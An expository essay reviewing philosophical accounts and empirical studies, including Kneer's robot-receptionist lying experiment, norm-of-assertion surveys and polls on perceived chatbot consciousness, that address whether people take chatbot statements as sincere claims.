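# Do people take chatbot statements as sincere claims? The empirical evidence

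## Three ways to take a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Siri, that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. People consult chatbots for facts, advice and company, and many of the replies are worded as plain statements, such as "The museum is free on Sundays." Philosophers dispute whether a program can state anything in the full sense of the word, but researchers can study how users take these statements by asking them, watching them and reading what they type.

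A user who asks a chatbot for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the reply "Ouagadougou" can take it in three ways. On the claim reading, she takes it as she would take the same answer from a colleague who had lived in West Africa. In her view, the chatbot has told her something, and if the answer is wrong, the chatbot got it wrong. On the text reading, she takes it as she takes the figure on a bathroom scale, as a machine's output that she can use or check, but that nobody has told her. On the pretense reading, she plays along, treating the chatbot as a knowledgeable character who has answered her while knowing that no such character exists. In all three cases she writes "Ouagadougou" on her quiz sheet, so an onlooker learns very little about how she took the answer.

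The claim reading depends on the notion of assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines as the act of claiming that something is the case. Others can hold a speaker to account for an assertion. In *The definition of assertion* (2024), Marsili distinguishes two parts of this accountability. Others may criticise the speaker if the statement turns out false, and the speaker must answer a fair challenge ("Is that true?") or take the statement back. Speakers are less accountable for a guess. Someone who says "I guess Luca kissed Mara" can shrug off the question "Do you really know that?", but couldn't if they had said flatly that Luca kissed Mara.

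An assertion is sincere when it expresses what the speaker believes. Liars also make assertions, but insincere ones. An actor who says on stage that he is in the biology department isn't asserting it, because nobody invites the audience to think he believes it. A hearer takes a statement as a sincere claim when they take it as an assertion that expresses what the speaker believes. They can also recognize an assertion without trusting it. For example, a customer who suspects a shop's chatbot of talking up the shop's own products may still be treating it as a speaker, though a dishonest one.

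A construal is how a user takes a statement, whatever the statement actually is. The word has a precedent in Clark and Fischer (2022). *Social robots as depictions of social agents* proposes that people construe a social robot much as they construe a hand puppet. On this account, they see the machinery, take it as a depiction of a character, and pretend to interact with the character. A user's construal can change, so the same person can banter with a chatbot in the evening and read its output like a train timetable the next morning.

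### Mallory's make-believe account

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) defends the pretense reading in detail. Mallory tries to explain how people can understand and learn from chatbot output when most theories of meaning imply that it is literally meaningless. Those theories require a speaker with intentions, a grasp of conventions or the right causal contact with the world. His answer borrows from another philosopher, Kendall Walton, who holds that something is fictional when the players of a game are supposed to imagine it. If a child declares that the floor is lava, for example, the players are supposed to imagine lava and act accordingly.

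In this theory, a prop is a real object that determines what the players are to imagine. With a doll, they are to imagine that it is a baby. An object can serve as a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose, as when an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana. The theory can therefore apply to chatbots, since a string of words can be a prop even if nobody meant anything by it. The software generates the string, and the user imagines that a character has spoken.

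So far, this account might leave the user with only a story. To explain how she can learn facts, Mallory needs another of Walton's distinctions, which *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) illustrates with two cases. A child who climbs on the couch and calls it a fire truck cares about the fire truck, and could have used a bathtub instead. Walton calls this content-oriented make-believe. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there cares about the stars, and uses the Greek hunter only to point them out. Walton calls this prop-oriented. Asking a chatbot for the capital of Burkina Faso is also prop-oriented, because the user goes along with the fiction of a character who answers so that she can learn about the real country. Whether she succeeds depends on how the software produced the words. Mallory's simplest case is the pocket calculator. Its marks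 reliably correspond to the right sums, so a person who treats them as answers learns arithmetic facts, which she would not learn from a Ouija board.

Mallory sets two conditions on any theory of chatbot speech. It must be descriptively adequate, meaning it fits how people actually engage with chatbots rather than how theorists think they should. It must also be epistemically adequate, meaning it explains how people gain knowledge from chatbots. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something, and a theory that makes this impossible or mysterious fails the second condition.

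A philosopher can work on the epistemic condition without collecting data, taking it as given that people do learn from chatbots. The descriptive condition is empirical, and so is Mallory's further thesis that delusion is "neither necessary nor even the norm" among users, since what is normal depends on how many people do it. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which discusses chatbots that imitate the dead, distinguishes prescriptive fictionalism, the view that users ought to treat the exchange as make-believe, from descriptive fictionalism, the view that they do. The paper calls the descriptive view a psychological claim that could be refuted by evidence that users systematically lose track of the fiction. It classifies Mallory's view as descriptive.

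Mallory himself offers little evidence. He reinterprets an anecdote about ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, and asks readers to consider their own dealings with ticket-booking systems. Otherwise, he argues by elimination. Either people believe that they are dealing with agents, in which case humanity faces delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale, or they make believe, which he finds more plausible. He grants that some users are deluded and suggests a way to identify them. Beliefs lead to other beliefs and worries, so a person who really took a program for an intelligent being should have qualms about switching it off at night.

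That test is a good one, but the elimination leaves out some possibilities. A user may treat the answer as a readout, neither believing in an agent nor imagining one. Or she may think that the chatbot makes claims without being anything like a person, much as people speak of a company claiming something. Mallory replies to the first suggestion that even a calculator requires make-believe, because nobody can use one without treating its marks as numerals and its output as an answer. But if every instrument with a display involves pretense, the text reading becomes part of the pretense reading, and it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the pretense reading. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, have a different objection to extending pretense this far, which is that it leaves no deep difference between an advanced chatbot and a calculator.

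Magnus and colleagues make the view testable. As they explain it, a user need not be aware of pretending, just as the stargazer need not be thinking about the hunter, but both can recognise the fiction if someone challenges them. So people who insist under questioning that the chatbot really did vouch for its answer are not pretending, at least not in this sense.

Petruzella (2026) defends the claim reading on philosophical grounds in *The Inconsistency Critique*, distinguishing an informant, whose word one can challenge and whose corrections one accepts, from a mere source, such as a thermometer. Petruzella argues that people ordinarily treat chatbots as informants. They push back, get annoyed at evasive replies, and take "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction and not merely as a different output. Petruzella concedes that sophisticated users may consistently do otherwise, and that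 the argument, which relies partly on readers' introspection, is not formal social science. Mallory also asks readers to consult their own experience but reaches the opposite conclusion, so introspection is unlikely to settle the matter.

### What each reading predicts

The three readings imply different reactions from users mainly when something goes wrong with an answer. The table lists what users would think and do if each reading were correct.

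| | Claim reading | Text reading | Pretense reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the chatbot lie? | Yes | No, it can only be inaccurate | Only as a character in the game |
| Who is at fault for an error? | The chatbot, perhaps along with its maker | The maker, or the user who relied on it | The maker or the user, once play stops |
| Do users ask it to explain or retract? | Yes, and its reply matters | Only to get better output | Yes, as a move in the game |
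| Do users check the answer? | Less often if they trust the speaker | As the instrument's record warrants | Yes if they want facts, no if they want the story |
| Do users repeat it as fact? | Yes, on the chatbot's word | Yes, on their own responsibility | Only when the play is prop-oriented |

Accusations of lying distinguish the readings most clearly, because only something that asserts can lie. As Petruzella puts it, people ask about a thermometer's calibration, never its honesty. The claim reading implies that accusing a chatbot of lying makes sense to users, though not that they will call every false answer a lie, since speakers also make honest mistakes. Under the pretense reading, users may well say that a chatbot lied, but in the way an audience says that Iago lies to Othello, without accusing the actor of lying. They should therefore withdraw the charge when asked whether they mean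 it literally.

Whom people blame for a false answer helps separate the claim reading from the other two, but does little to separate those two from each other. If the chatbot asserted something false, it is open to criticism in Marsili's sense. If it is an instrument, the blame goes to whoever built it, sold it or used it carelessly. The blame falls on the same people under the pretense reading, because Clark and Fischer hold that those who play along with a robot's character also recognise its designers, makers and owners as the authorities responsible for it. If users blame the company, that would therefore be evidence against a pure claim reading, but it wouldn't show whether they treat the answer as text or as pretense. Even the evidence against the claim reading would be weak, because people also blame employers for what employees say.

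Requests for explanation also need careful interpretation because a person might type "Are you sure?" just to get a second answer, without thinking of the chatbot as a speaker. How she uses the reply is better evidence. If an apology or a stated reason changes how far she thinks the chatbot has made up for its error, she is treating it as answerable for what it said, which she is not doing if she simply compares the two outputs.

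Whether users check a chatbot's answer is even weaker evidence of how they take it, because users who take it differently may check it in the same way. A trusting user who hears a claim may not check it, since an assertion gives the hearer some licence to leave the burden of proof with the speaker. But hardly anyone checks a calculator either. Under the text reading, how much users check should depend on the instrument's known error rate, so a user who has learned that chatbots often invent references should look up references and perhaps nothing else. A user who hears a claim from a speaker with the same record might do the same.

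According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Brandom holds that an assertion authorises the hearer to claim whatever follows from it. On some accounts, a hearer who repeats the assertion may also pass challenges back to the original speaker. Someone who reads the time off a clock has no one to pass challenges to and must vouch for the time herself. People's wording is limited evidence of how they take a chatbot's answer. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" sounds like a report of an assertion, but people also say that the clock says ten, and Mallory treats the Siri sentence as literally false but useful for conveying a fact about the cinema outside the game of make-believe. How the person responds when a friend says the film is at nine would be more informative.

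### Reliance, and the two kinds of measure

Reliance means acting on an answer or adopting it as one's own. It is relatively easy to record in an experiment, but by itself it does not show which of the three ways a person has taken the answer. Engineers rely on calculators and hikers on maps without thinking that these tools have sincerely told them anything. In Walton's example of a map of Italy, a person who hears that Crotone lies on the arch of the boot can find the town without believing that Italy is a boot. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that chatbots might pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do, as indicators rather than informants. He also quotes a case from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller in which an airport loudspeaker carries the same announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it; passengers presumably go to the same gate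 in both cases.

A user's distrust of a chatbot also doesn't show that she thinks it makes no claims. A juror who disbelieves a witness has still heard the witness assert something, and a user who looks up everything a chatbot tells her may regard it as an unreliable speaker. How much people rely on a source depends mostly on how accurate they think it is, and a person could hold any of the three readings whatever she thinks of the chatbot's accuracy.

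Evidence on how people take a chatbot's answers comes from stated and revealed measures. Stated measures record what people say in surveys and interviews, such as whether they think a chatbot can believe something or lie. Revealed measures record what people do with the answers, such as following, checking or disputing them. Both are hard to interpret. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that a person might express by calling a chatbot conscious, including giving the answer a survey seems to expect, imagining that the chatbot is conscious, accepting the idea as a working premise, and believing it. Rueben (2023) doubts that people can report well on how they construe social robots, since they may have little insight into the process, and the same doubt applies to chatbots. Revealed measures avoid that problem, but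 people also rely on maps and calculators without taking them to make sincere claims. The two kinds of measure can also conflict within one person. Peters describes a user who sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious but still feels guilty after insulting one.

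## Whether people apply the rules of lying and honest assertion to machines

If people treat machines as speakers, they should be willing to say that a machine has lied. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with a story about a hotel receptionist who was either a human or a robot.

### A robot at the hotel desk

Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. He excluded those who failed a check on attention or comprehension, rushed the main task or were not native English speakers, which left 333. In the story, Ken is a receptionist at the Hotel Carlton in London. He knows Mary, the manager, does her paperwork on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. One Monday afternoon a guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks Mary is in her office, but he answers,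 "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that he was an advanced AI-driven robot that could make its own decisions. Kneer also varied where Mary was. In one version she was in her office, which made Ken's statement false. In the other she had gone out on errands without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true but he believed it was false. Participants then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, and whether he actually did. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much blame he deserved.

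The table shows the share who answered yes. Kneer reports the percentages for lying, and the other rows are calculated from his regression coefficients.

| | Human, statement false | Robot, statement false | Human, statement true by accident | Robot, statement true by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

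When the statement was false, participants were just as likely to say the robot had lied as to say the human had. When it was true by accident, somewhat fewer said the robot had lied, but only 143 people read those versions and the gap could be due to chance. The only clear difference was that participants were more likely to think the human had meant to deceive than that the robot had when the statement was accidentally true. Kneer suggests that this explains the smaller gap in the answers about lying. Participants blamed Ken less when his statement happened to be true, but in both versions they blamed the robot about as much as the human.

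The accidentally true statement is the experiment's best evidence against the text reading. Nobody complains about a bathroom scale that shows the right weight, yet nearly two thirds of participants said that the robot had lied when its statement was true. They seem to have judged the robot by what it believed and what it was trying to do, which is how people judge each other.

However, Kneer had told participants what the robot believed. In the story, Ken "knows" Mary's habits and "thinks" she is in her office, and he has a man's name and makes his own decisions. Participants therefore never had to decide whether a machine can believe anything. Their answers show that people will apply the ordinary concept of lying to a machine once they accept that it believes one thing and says another. They don't show whether people accept this about the chatbots on their phones. Almotahari lists Kneer's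 paper among works holding that chatbots make assertions, but its experiment concerns what people think, and Kneer grants that robots may lack intentions in the sense that demanding philosophical accounts require.

The experiment also does not rule out the pretense reading. Ken is a character in a story, so participants may have called him a liar only as an audience calls Iago one. Kneer points to a related experiment he ran with Stuart that partly addresses this worry. They asked people whether an artificial agent in a morally charged story had knowledge, and offered a weaker answer with "knowledge" in scare quotes. Most people rejected the weaker answer. But that experiment was about knowledge, not lying, and people do not always attribute mental states to machines so readily. In another study Kneer cites, participants who accepted a machine's painting as art still refused to say that the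 machine had wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one.

Kneer had a draft of the paper in 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he modelled his robot on the machines that staff some Japanese hotel desks. He called for replications with other scenarios, with pictures of the robots, and with real robots in a laboratory. Later studies have covered more cases. For example, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* compared robots that lie with robots that conceal or feign an ability. But participants in these experiments judge a machine they have only read about.

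### What ChatGPT users say about false answers

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people in the UK and the US about answers they had received themselves. All of them had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had said in a screening survey that it had given them deceptive responses, so the results can't show what share of users regard false answers as deception.

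The researchers also use "deceptive" unusually broadly. They borrow the term "banal deception" from the media scholar Natale for misleading output that requires no intention on the machine's part. Participants chose from a list of deceptions the researchers had drawn up, most often oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (47%), followed by factual inaccuracies (40%), misleading implications (27%) and fabricated stories (16%). A ten-year-old encyclopedia is both oversimplified and outdated, but no one thinks it is lying. A participant could choose most of these options under any of the three readings.

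The survey's question about responsibility is a little more informative. Half of the participants held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for misleading answers, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10% held users responsible. The 21% who chose ChatGPT could have chosen its makers instead, so their answer fits the claim reading better than the text reading. This is still weak evidence, because people also blame machines that make no claims, such as a car that won't start.

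In January and February 2024 the researchers interviewed 12 of these participants. Nine said that ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, because it has no consciousness, and that it should not bear responsibility. One of them, an engineer at a robotics company, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." A solicitor said that an AI system might count as deceptive if people trained it to spread misleading information, but did not think ChatGPT was such a system.

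These interviews can be reconciled with Kneer's experiment, in which 92% said that the robot had lied, because in both studies people tie lying to what the speaker believes and intends. Kneer's participants had a story that gave the robot a belief, while ChatGPT's users had only the false answer and saw no intention behind it. The two groups may well share a concept of lying but differ in what they assume about the machine.

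The interviewees may still have thought ChatGPT made claims. The engineer also attributed its errors to "lack of knowledge", which is how people explain the mistakes of a sincere speaker, but not those of a measuring instrument. Three others, including the solicitor, had the impression that ChatGPT tries to put together something that sounds right whatever the question. That is closer to the text reading, although people describe human bluffers in much the same way. These interviews are a poor basis for estimating how common either attitude is, because there were only 12 interviewees and all of them had already agreed in a survey that ChatGPT's answers could be deceptive.

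### How experiments measure the norm of assertion

Augustine, quoted by Kneer and Marsili in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, held that someone who says what he believes is not lying but may still be at fault, for instance because he "thinks he knows what he knows not". The engineer's complaint about ChatGPT is about this kind of fault. Such a speaker fails to meet a standard called the norm of assertion, and philosophers disagree about how demanding it is. Each row of the table gives one proposed rule and what it implies for three speakers.

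| A person may state something only if | She knows the answer | She has good reasons but is wrong | She guesses and is right by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| she knows it | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| it is true | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| she believes it for good reasons | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| she believes it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if she believes her guess |

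To find out which rule people follow, researchers write a story about a speaker in one of these positions and ask whether she should, or may, make the statement. The middle column is the most useful. If people approve of a false statement that the speaker had good reasons to believe, they require neither truth nor knowledge, since nobody can know something false.

Turri, in *The Distinctive "Should" of Assertability*, found that people require assertions to be true. He told 200 Americans about Maria, a watch collector who is asked whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner. She checks her inventory, which is highly reliable but not perfect, and it lists the watch. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Maria should say she has it. The average was 6.4 when the inventory was right and 3.0 when it was wrong, although Maria had the same evidence in both cases. Whether the person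 asking was a curious neighbour or a federal prosecutor made no significant difference.

Turri wanted to know whether this "should" belongs to assertion itself or reflects other concerns, such as manners or morals. He compares it to chess, where a player should make the move that gives checkmate, even if there are reasons outside the game to let a child win. To test this, he also had participants rate how false, immoral, irrational, impolite and illegal Maria's statement would be. Their ratings of falsehood best predicted their verdicts. He got a similar result with 104 people and a story about a father who hears two bangs and has to tell his son whether they were gunshots. Agreement that he should say they were averaged 5.8 when a hunter had fired a gun and 2.6 when a car had backfired.

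Kneer (2018) got a very different result in *The norm of assertion* with a story about June, who reads the time off a station clock and tells a friend on the phone that it is half past five. June doesn't know that the clock stopped weeks ago, and it is really 4:18. Only 1% to 3% of participants thought that her statement was true, but 65% said that she should make it, and 85% said yes when Kneer asked whether it was "appropriate" or whether she was "permitted" to make it. A story about a man who doesn't know that his friend has swapped her American car for a German one gave almost the same figures, 65% for "should" and 90% for "appropriate".

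*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) then repeated the car story in three languages. Between 75% and 83% of participants in each country said that the man should make the false statement. In another story, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. At least 96% in every country approved of his answer when he had found the flight on the departure list, but between 2% and 12% did when he had only a hunch. People in all three countries seemed to care much more about whether a speaker had good reasons for a statement than about whether it was true.

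Kneer and Marsili trace much of the disagreement to the word "should". People use it to give advice about arriving on time, as in "you should take the 8:15", and to cite a rule, as in "you should pay the fare". Marsili and Wiegmann repeated Turri's experiment about Maria and asked participants what they had meant by saying that she should not claim to own the watch. Most had meant that the claim would not achieve her aim, rather than that it would break a rule. When the researchers changed the story to emphasize the rule, most participants accepted the false statement. Maria's inventory may have caused another problem, because she knows it contains some mistakes and so has a reason to doubt it.

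Defenders of the truth rule can reply that June may have broken the rule, and that participants called her statement appropriate because she had a good excuse. Similarly, if you promise to collect a friend from the airport and your car breaks down on the way, you have broken the promise, but no one holds it against you. Turri and Blouw offer some support for this reply, since they found that about half of people deny that any rule was broken when someone breaks it blamelessly. But the approval in Kneer's studies is usually well above half. Marsili and Wiegmann also let participants say that the speaker had broken the rule inadvertently, and almost no one did.

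Kneer and Marsili produced some of the studies they defend, but they have the stronger case. They hold that truth still matters because it determines whether an assertion succeeds, while good reasons determine whether the speaker was entitled to make it. A false assertion made for good reasons is like a missed penalty in football, which fails to score but breaks no rule.

### The Gate 42 study

Kneer now leads NIHAI, short for Norms in Language-based Human-AI Interaction, a European project that investigates what people expect of statements by AI systems. The University of Graz describes a preliminary study in which the team put a version of the airport question to more than 3,000 people. Participants imagined asking at an airport counter which gate their flight to Paris leaves from and hearing "Gate 42". There were four versions of what lay behind the answer:

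- The person at the counter doesn't know, guesses, and is wrong.
- The person says Gate 42 because the flight normally leaves from there, though this could be wrong.
- The person doesn't know, guesses, and happens to be right.
- The person knows that it is Gate 42, and it is.

Most participants disliked both guesses, including the lucky one, and regarded the answer from knowledge as successful communication. They also accepted the answer based on the usual gate and, according to Kneer, did so even if it was wrong, provided the person had a good reason for giving it. This matches his earlier findings about human speakers.

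Participants were stricter when a chatbot gave the answer. Kneer says that they accepted only entirely correct and truthful information from it, so the good reason that had excused the human did not excuse the chatbot. He adds that people lose all trust in a chatbot when they realise that it may be giving false information deliberately. This seems to conflict with what ChatGPT users told Zhan and colleagues, which was that the system does nothing deliberately. However, people could deny that today's chatbots have intentions and still be alarmed by one that did.

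Only the university's summary of the study seems to be public, and it doesn't include percentages or the wording of the questions. *NIHAI*, a progress report from HERA, the European humanities programme that helps fund the project, lists the comparisons of chatbots with human speakers as ongoing, with papers in preparation. It also mentions a preprint by Kneer, Loi and Christen on trust and responsibility, and a paper under review on whether fictionalism can explain "simulated assertions".

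The missing wording matters because in Kneer's earlier work, answers shifted by 20 percentage points or more when "should" replaced "appropriate". The summary refers to "successful" communication, but on Kneer and Marsili's account a false assertion is unsuccessful, however good the speaker's reasons. If participants called the clerk's wrong answer successful, they presumably meant something like "acceptable". They may have used the word differently for the chatbot. Some may have meant only that a traveller who goes to the wrong gate has not got what she needed, which is true whether a clerk or a chatbot sent her there.

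### A rule for speakers or a standard for instruments

If the full results bear out the summary, people may be treating chatbot statements as claims and holding them to a stricter norm of assertion than human statements. People also hold some humans to stricter standards than others. For example, someone might forgive a neighbour for misremembering the dose of a medicine, but not a pharmacist.

However, people would give the same pattern of answers about an airport departures board. If the board shows Gate 42 and the flight leaves from Gate 17, the board is wrong, and nobody excuses it because the flight usually leaves from 42. A board has no reasons, good or bad, for what it shows. Passengers expect it to be right, and when it isn't, they conclude that it is faulty or that someone failed to update it. People who treat a chatbot this way will seem very strict about its statements, even though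 they are not applying any rule about statements.

The lucky guess doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Participants who apply the knowledge rule to chatbots should reject a lucky guess, because the rule forbids it. But people also reject instruments that are right by luck, such as June's station clock, which needs repair even though it shows the correct time twice a day.

People may also apply the same rule to the clerk and the chatbot but expect the chatbot to have better evidence. A clerk who remembers the usual gate has some basis for an answer. If people assume that an airport's chatbot is connected to live flight data, they may think that knowing the flight usually leaves from gate 42 is a poor reason for it to give any answer. Researchers could test this fairly easily by stating in the story that the clerk and the chatbot have the same timetable and no other information.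 If participants then treated the two alike, that would mean they apply the same rule to both.

If the difference remains, the researchers need to know what participants are objecting to. They could adapt a question from Marsili and Wiegmann's follow-up to the story about Maria. After the false but well-supported answer, participants could choose either, both or neither of two descriptions: "The chatbot should not have told the passenger that the flight leaves from Gate 42" and "The chatbot did not work properly." Researchers could ask the same question about the clerk and a departures board, then compare the answers. People who hold the chatbot to a rule of assertion should choose the first description for the chatbot but not its equivalent for the board, while people who see the chatbot as an instrument should choose the second for both machines.

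In a further version of the story, the chatbot could answer, "It is usually Gate 42, but I can't confirm that for today." This answer doesn't flatly assert anything beyond the speaker's evidence, so most of the participants' criticism should disappear if they were applying a rule of assertion. If they wanted a correct readout, they should remain dissatisfied, because they still don't know the gate.

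The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* describes plans to measure how much agency people see in an AI system and how far they project a mind onto it. The team may already be collecting this data, which could help explain why people are strict with chatbots. If people are strict because they regard chatbots as instruments, those who see the least mind in them should be the strictest. If people are instead applying a stricter rule for speakers, there is no reason to expect that pattern, and the opposite might well be true.

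## Surveys of what people think chatbots believe and feel

A sincere claim expresses what the speaker believes, so people who take a chatbot's answers as sincere claims should also think it has beliefs. Kneer's hotel story stipulated that the robot had beliefs, whereas surveys can ask about real chatbots. But the best-known surveys ask mainly whether chatbots are conscious, which is a different question from whether they have beliefs.

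*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reported an early survey of this kind. In July 2023, 300 US residents read a short description of ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third of participants chose 1. The headline figure of 67% counts everyone who chose a higher number.

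### What the two-thirds figure counts

The 67% includes everyone who chose 2 or more, so a participant who chose 2 counts as much as one who chose 100. The average rating was just under 26, so fewer than half of the participants could have chosen a rating in the upper half of the scale. If half had chosen 51 and the rest had chosen 1, the average would already have been 26.

A rating of 20 is also ambiguous. It could mean a 20% chance that ChatGPT is conscious, or certainty that it is slightly conscious. Colombatto and Fleming describe the result both ways, as "some possibility" of consciousness in their abstract and as "varying degrees" of it in their conclusion. The scale also has no "don't know" option, so people who don't know have to pick a number, and any number except 1 puts them among the two-thirds.

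Some later accounts made the finding sound much stronger. *Is AI conscious?* (2024), a notice from Colombatto's university, the University of Waterloo, says "Most people say yes". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* opens by saying that most people believe these systems have conscious experiences "just like humans". Even Peters, who is careful about what such answers mean, writes that most participants in this survey and a Korean one "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious", although the Korean survey was about Claude.

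In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans the same question in the summer of 2024. 57% chose more than 1, but the median rating was 6 out of 100. A Polish survey of 1,736 people, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, used a similar scale and found that 74% attributed "at least minimal consciousness" to ChatGPT. Like the American figure, the 74% could include many people who gave very low ratings.

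Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, avoided some of the ambiguity by asking for a probability. In May 2024 they surveyed a representative sample of 825 US adults, along with 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, defined as having a point of view of one's own from which one perceives and feels things. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave much larger numbers.

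Colombatto and Fleming took their result as evidence of a gap between ordinary intuitions and expert opinion. Dreksler and colleagues' figures suggest that the gap is small, at least between the public and AI researchers, who may not know much about consciousness. The public's median of 5% is also close to the median rating of 6 that Colombatto and colleagues found a few weeks later. The typical American in 2024 seems to have considered chatbot consciousness very unlikely but possible.

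When surveys let people say they don't know whether AI is sentient, many do. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes representative US surveys from 2021 and 2023 that asked whether any existing AI was sentient, meaning able to have feelings. About 19% said yes, 42% said no and 39% were not sure. Those who said yes may not have been thinking of chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of US adults named chatbots as the technology that first came to mind when they thought about AI, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.

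The highest ratings came from the Korean survey. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, had 123 South Koreans read 99 passages from conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and score how conscious it seemed in each. Participants then rated how likely it was that Claude had subjective consciousness, from 1 (completely unlikely) to 5. The paper emphasises that over 90% chose more than 1, which again includes people who chose 2. But 46% chose 4 or 5, so here a large share leaned towards yes.

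The procedure may explain much of this. Participants had just read passages in which Claude reflected on itself and expressed emotions, and Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which as few as three chatbot answers made people attribute more mental capacities to the system. The sample was also unusual, since over 90% of participants had a university degree and 70% were under 40.

The American percentages need some caution too. Colombatto and colleagues recruited their 410 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found substantial differences in attitudes to AI, although the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex. Most of these surveys are also at least two years old,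 and chatbots have since become far more capable and more widely used.

A more recent representative survey, reported in Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), found in May 2026 that 22% of US adults who use chatbots had felt manipulated when using them. Manipulation normally requires someone with an aim, so these users may have seen intentions in the chatbot. But they may instead have been complaining about its makers, just as a gambler who feels manipulated by a slot machine can mean the company that designed it.

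### Knowing is not feeling

None of the figures so far shows whether people think chatbots have beliefs. To make a sincere claim, a speaker needs beliefs and some intention to put the claim forward. It is much less obvious that she needs feelings. When a colleague says the printer is broken, her listeners take her word for it without considering whether she has feelings.

Colombatto and colleagues measured the two kinds of mental state separately. Besides answering the question about consciousness, participants rated from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of 20 things. The ten items related to intelligence, including knowing, reasoning, deciding and planning, averaged 59. The ten related to experience, including happiness, fear, guilt and hope, averaged 12. Ratings within each group tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that participants were making two judgments about ChatGPT's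 mind rather than one.

People who rated ChatGPT as more capable of experience, such as having feelings, also rated it as more conscious. Their ratings of its intelligence made less difference. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika also gave higher consciousness ratings, but frequent users of ordinary chatbots did not. The consciousness surveys therefore mainly measure whether people think chatbots can feel, which matters less for assertion than whether people think they are intelligent. A person could answer "1" on Colombatto and Fleming's scale and still be quite sure that ChatGPT knows the capital of Burkina Faso.

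The Korean data support the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues scored each passage for eight features and tested which ones were associated with higher or lower ratings of consciousness for each participant. The features predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 participants. Self-reflection and expressions of emotion were the main features that raised ratings. Knowledge was the main feature that lowered them, with a significant effect for 39 participants. So a chatbot tends to seem least conscious when it is reciting facts, which is also when its output looks most like a series of assertions.

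The average of 59 for intelligence is the best evidence in these surveys that people attribute to chatbots the kind of mental state a sincere claim requires. But several of the words on the list can also describe purely mechanical functions. People say that a computer has "memory" and that a satnav "plans" a route without thinking that either has a mind. A participant who rated ChatGPT highly for knowing may have meant only that it contains a lot of information, as an encyclopedia does. Participants also did not rate whether ChatGPT believes things or means what it says.

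Dreksler and colleagues found some signs that people connect having feelings with being answerable for what one says. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a judge, a therapist or an author of complex books, whereas most researchers did not think so for any of the tasks in the survey. Large majorities of both groups agreed that AI systems with subjective experience should behave honestly and be held accountable for their actions. However, respondents answered that question only about systems they were to imagine having subjective experience, and they might have demanded the same honesty from systems without it.

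### Ten attitudes behind one sentence

If a survey asked whether ChatGPT believes what it says and most people answered yes, their answers still wouldn't show how committed they were to that view. Peters lists ten attitudes people can take toward the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious", arranged by how committed the speaker is. Practical commitment is a readiness to say the sentence. Epistemic commitment means treating it as true in one's own thinking, and a person can have the first without the second.

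People can say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it, for at least three reasons. In strategic pretence, the speaker says or implies that a chatbot is conscious to gain something, and is ready to take it back. Peters's example is the company behind Replika, which markets its chatbot as an "empathetic friend" while a help page on its website denies that Replika is sentient. In conformist affirmation, which is more familiar to pollsters, respondents give whatever answer seems to be expected. That may be yes, since the media often describe chatbots in psychological terms, but some people may say no to avoid looking gullible. In allegiance affirmation, the speaker wants to show loyalty to a group, such as a forum for Replika fans.

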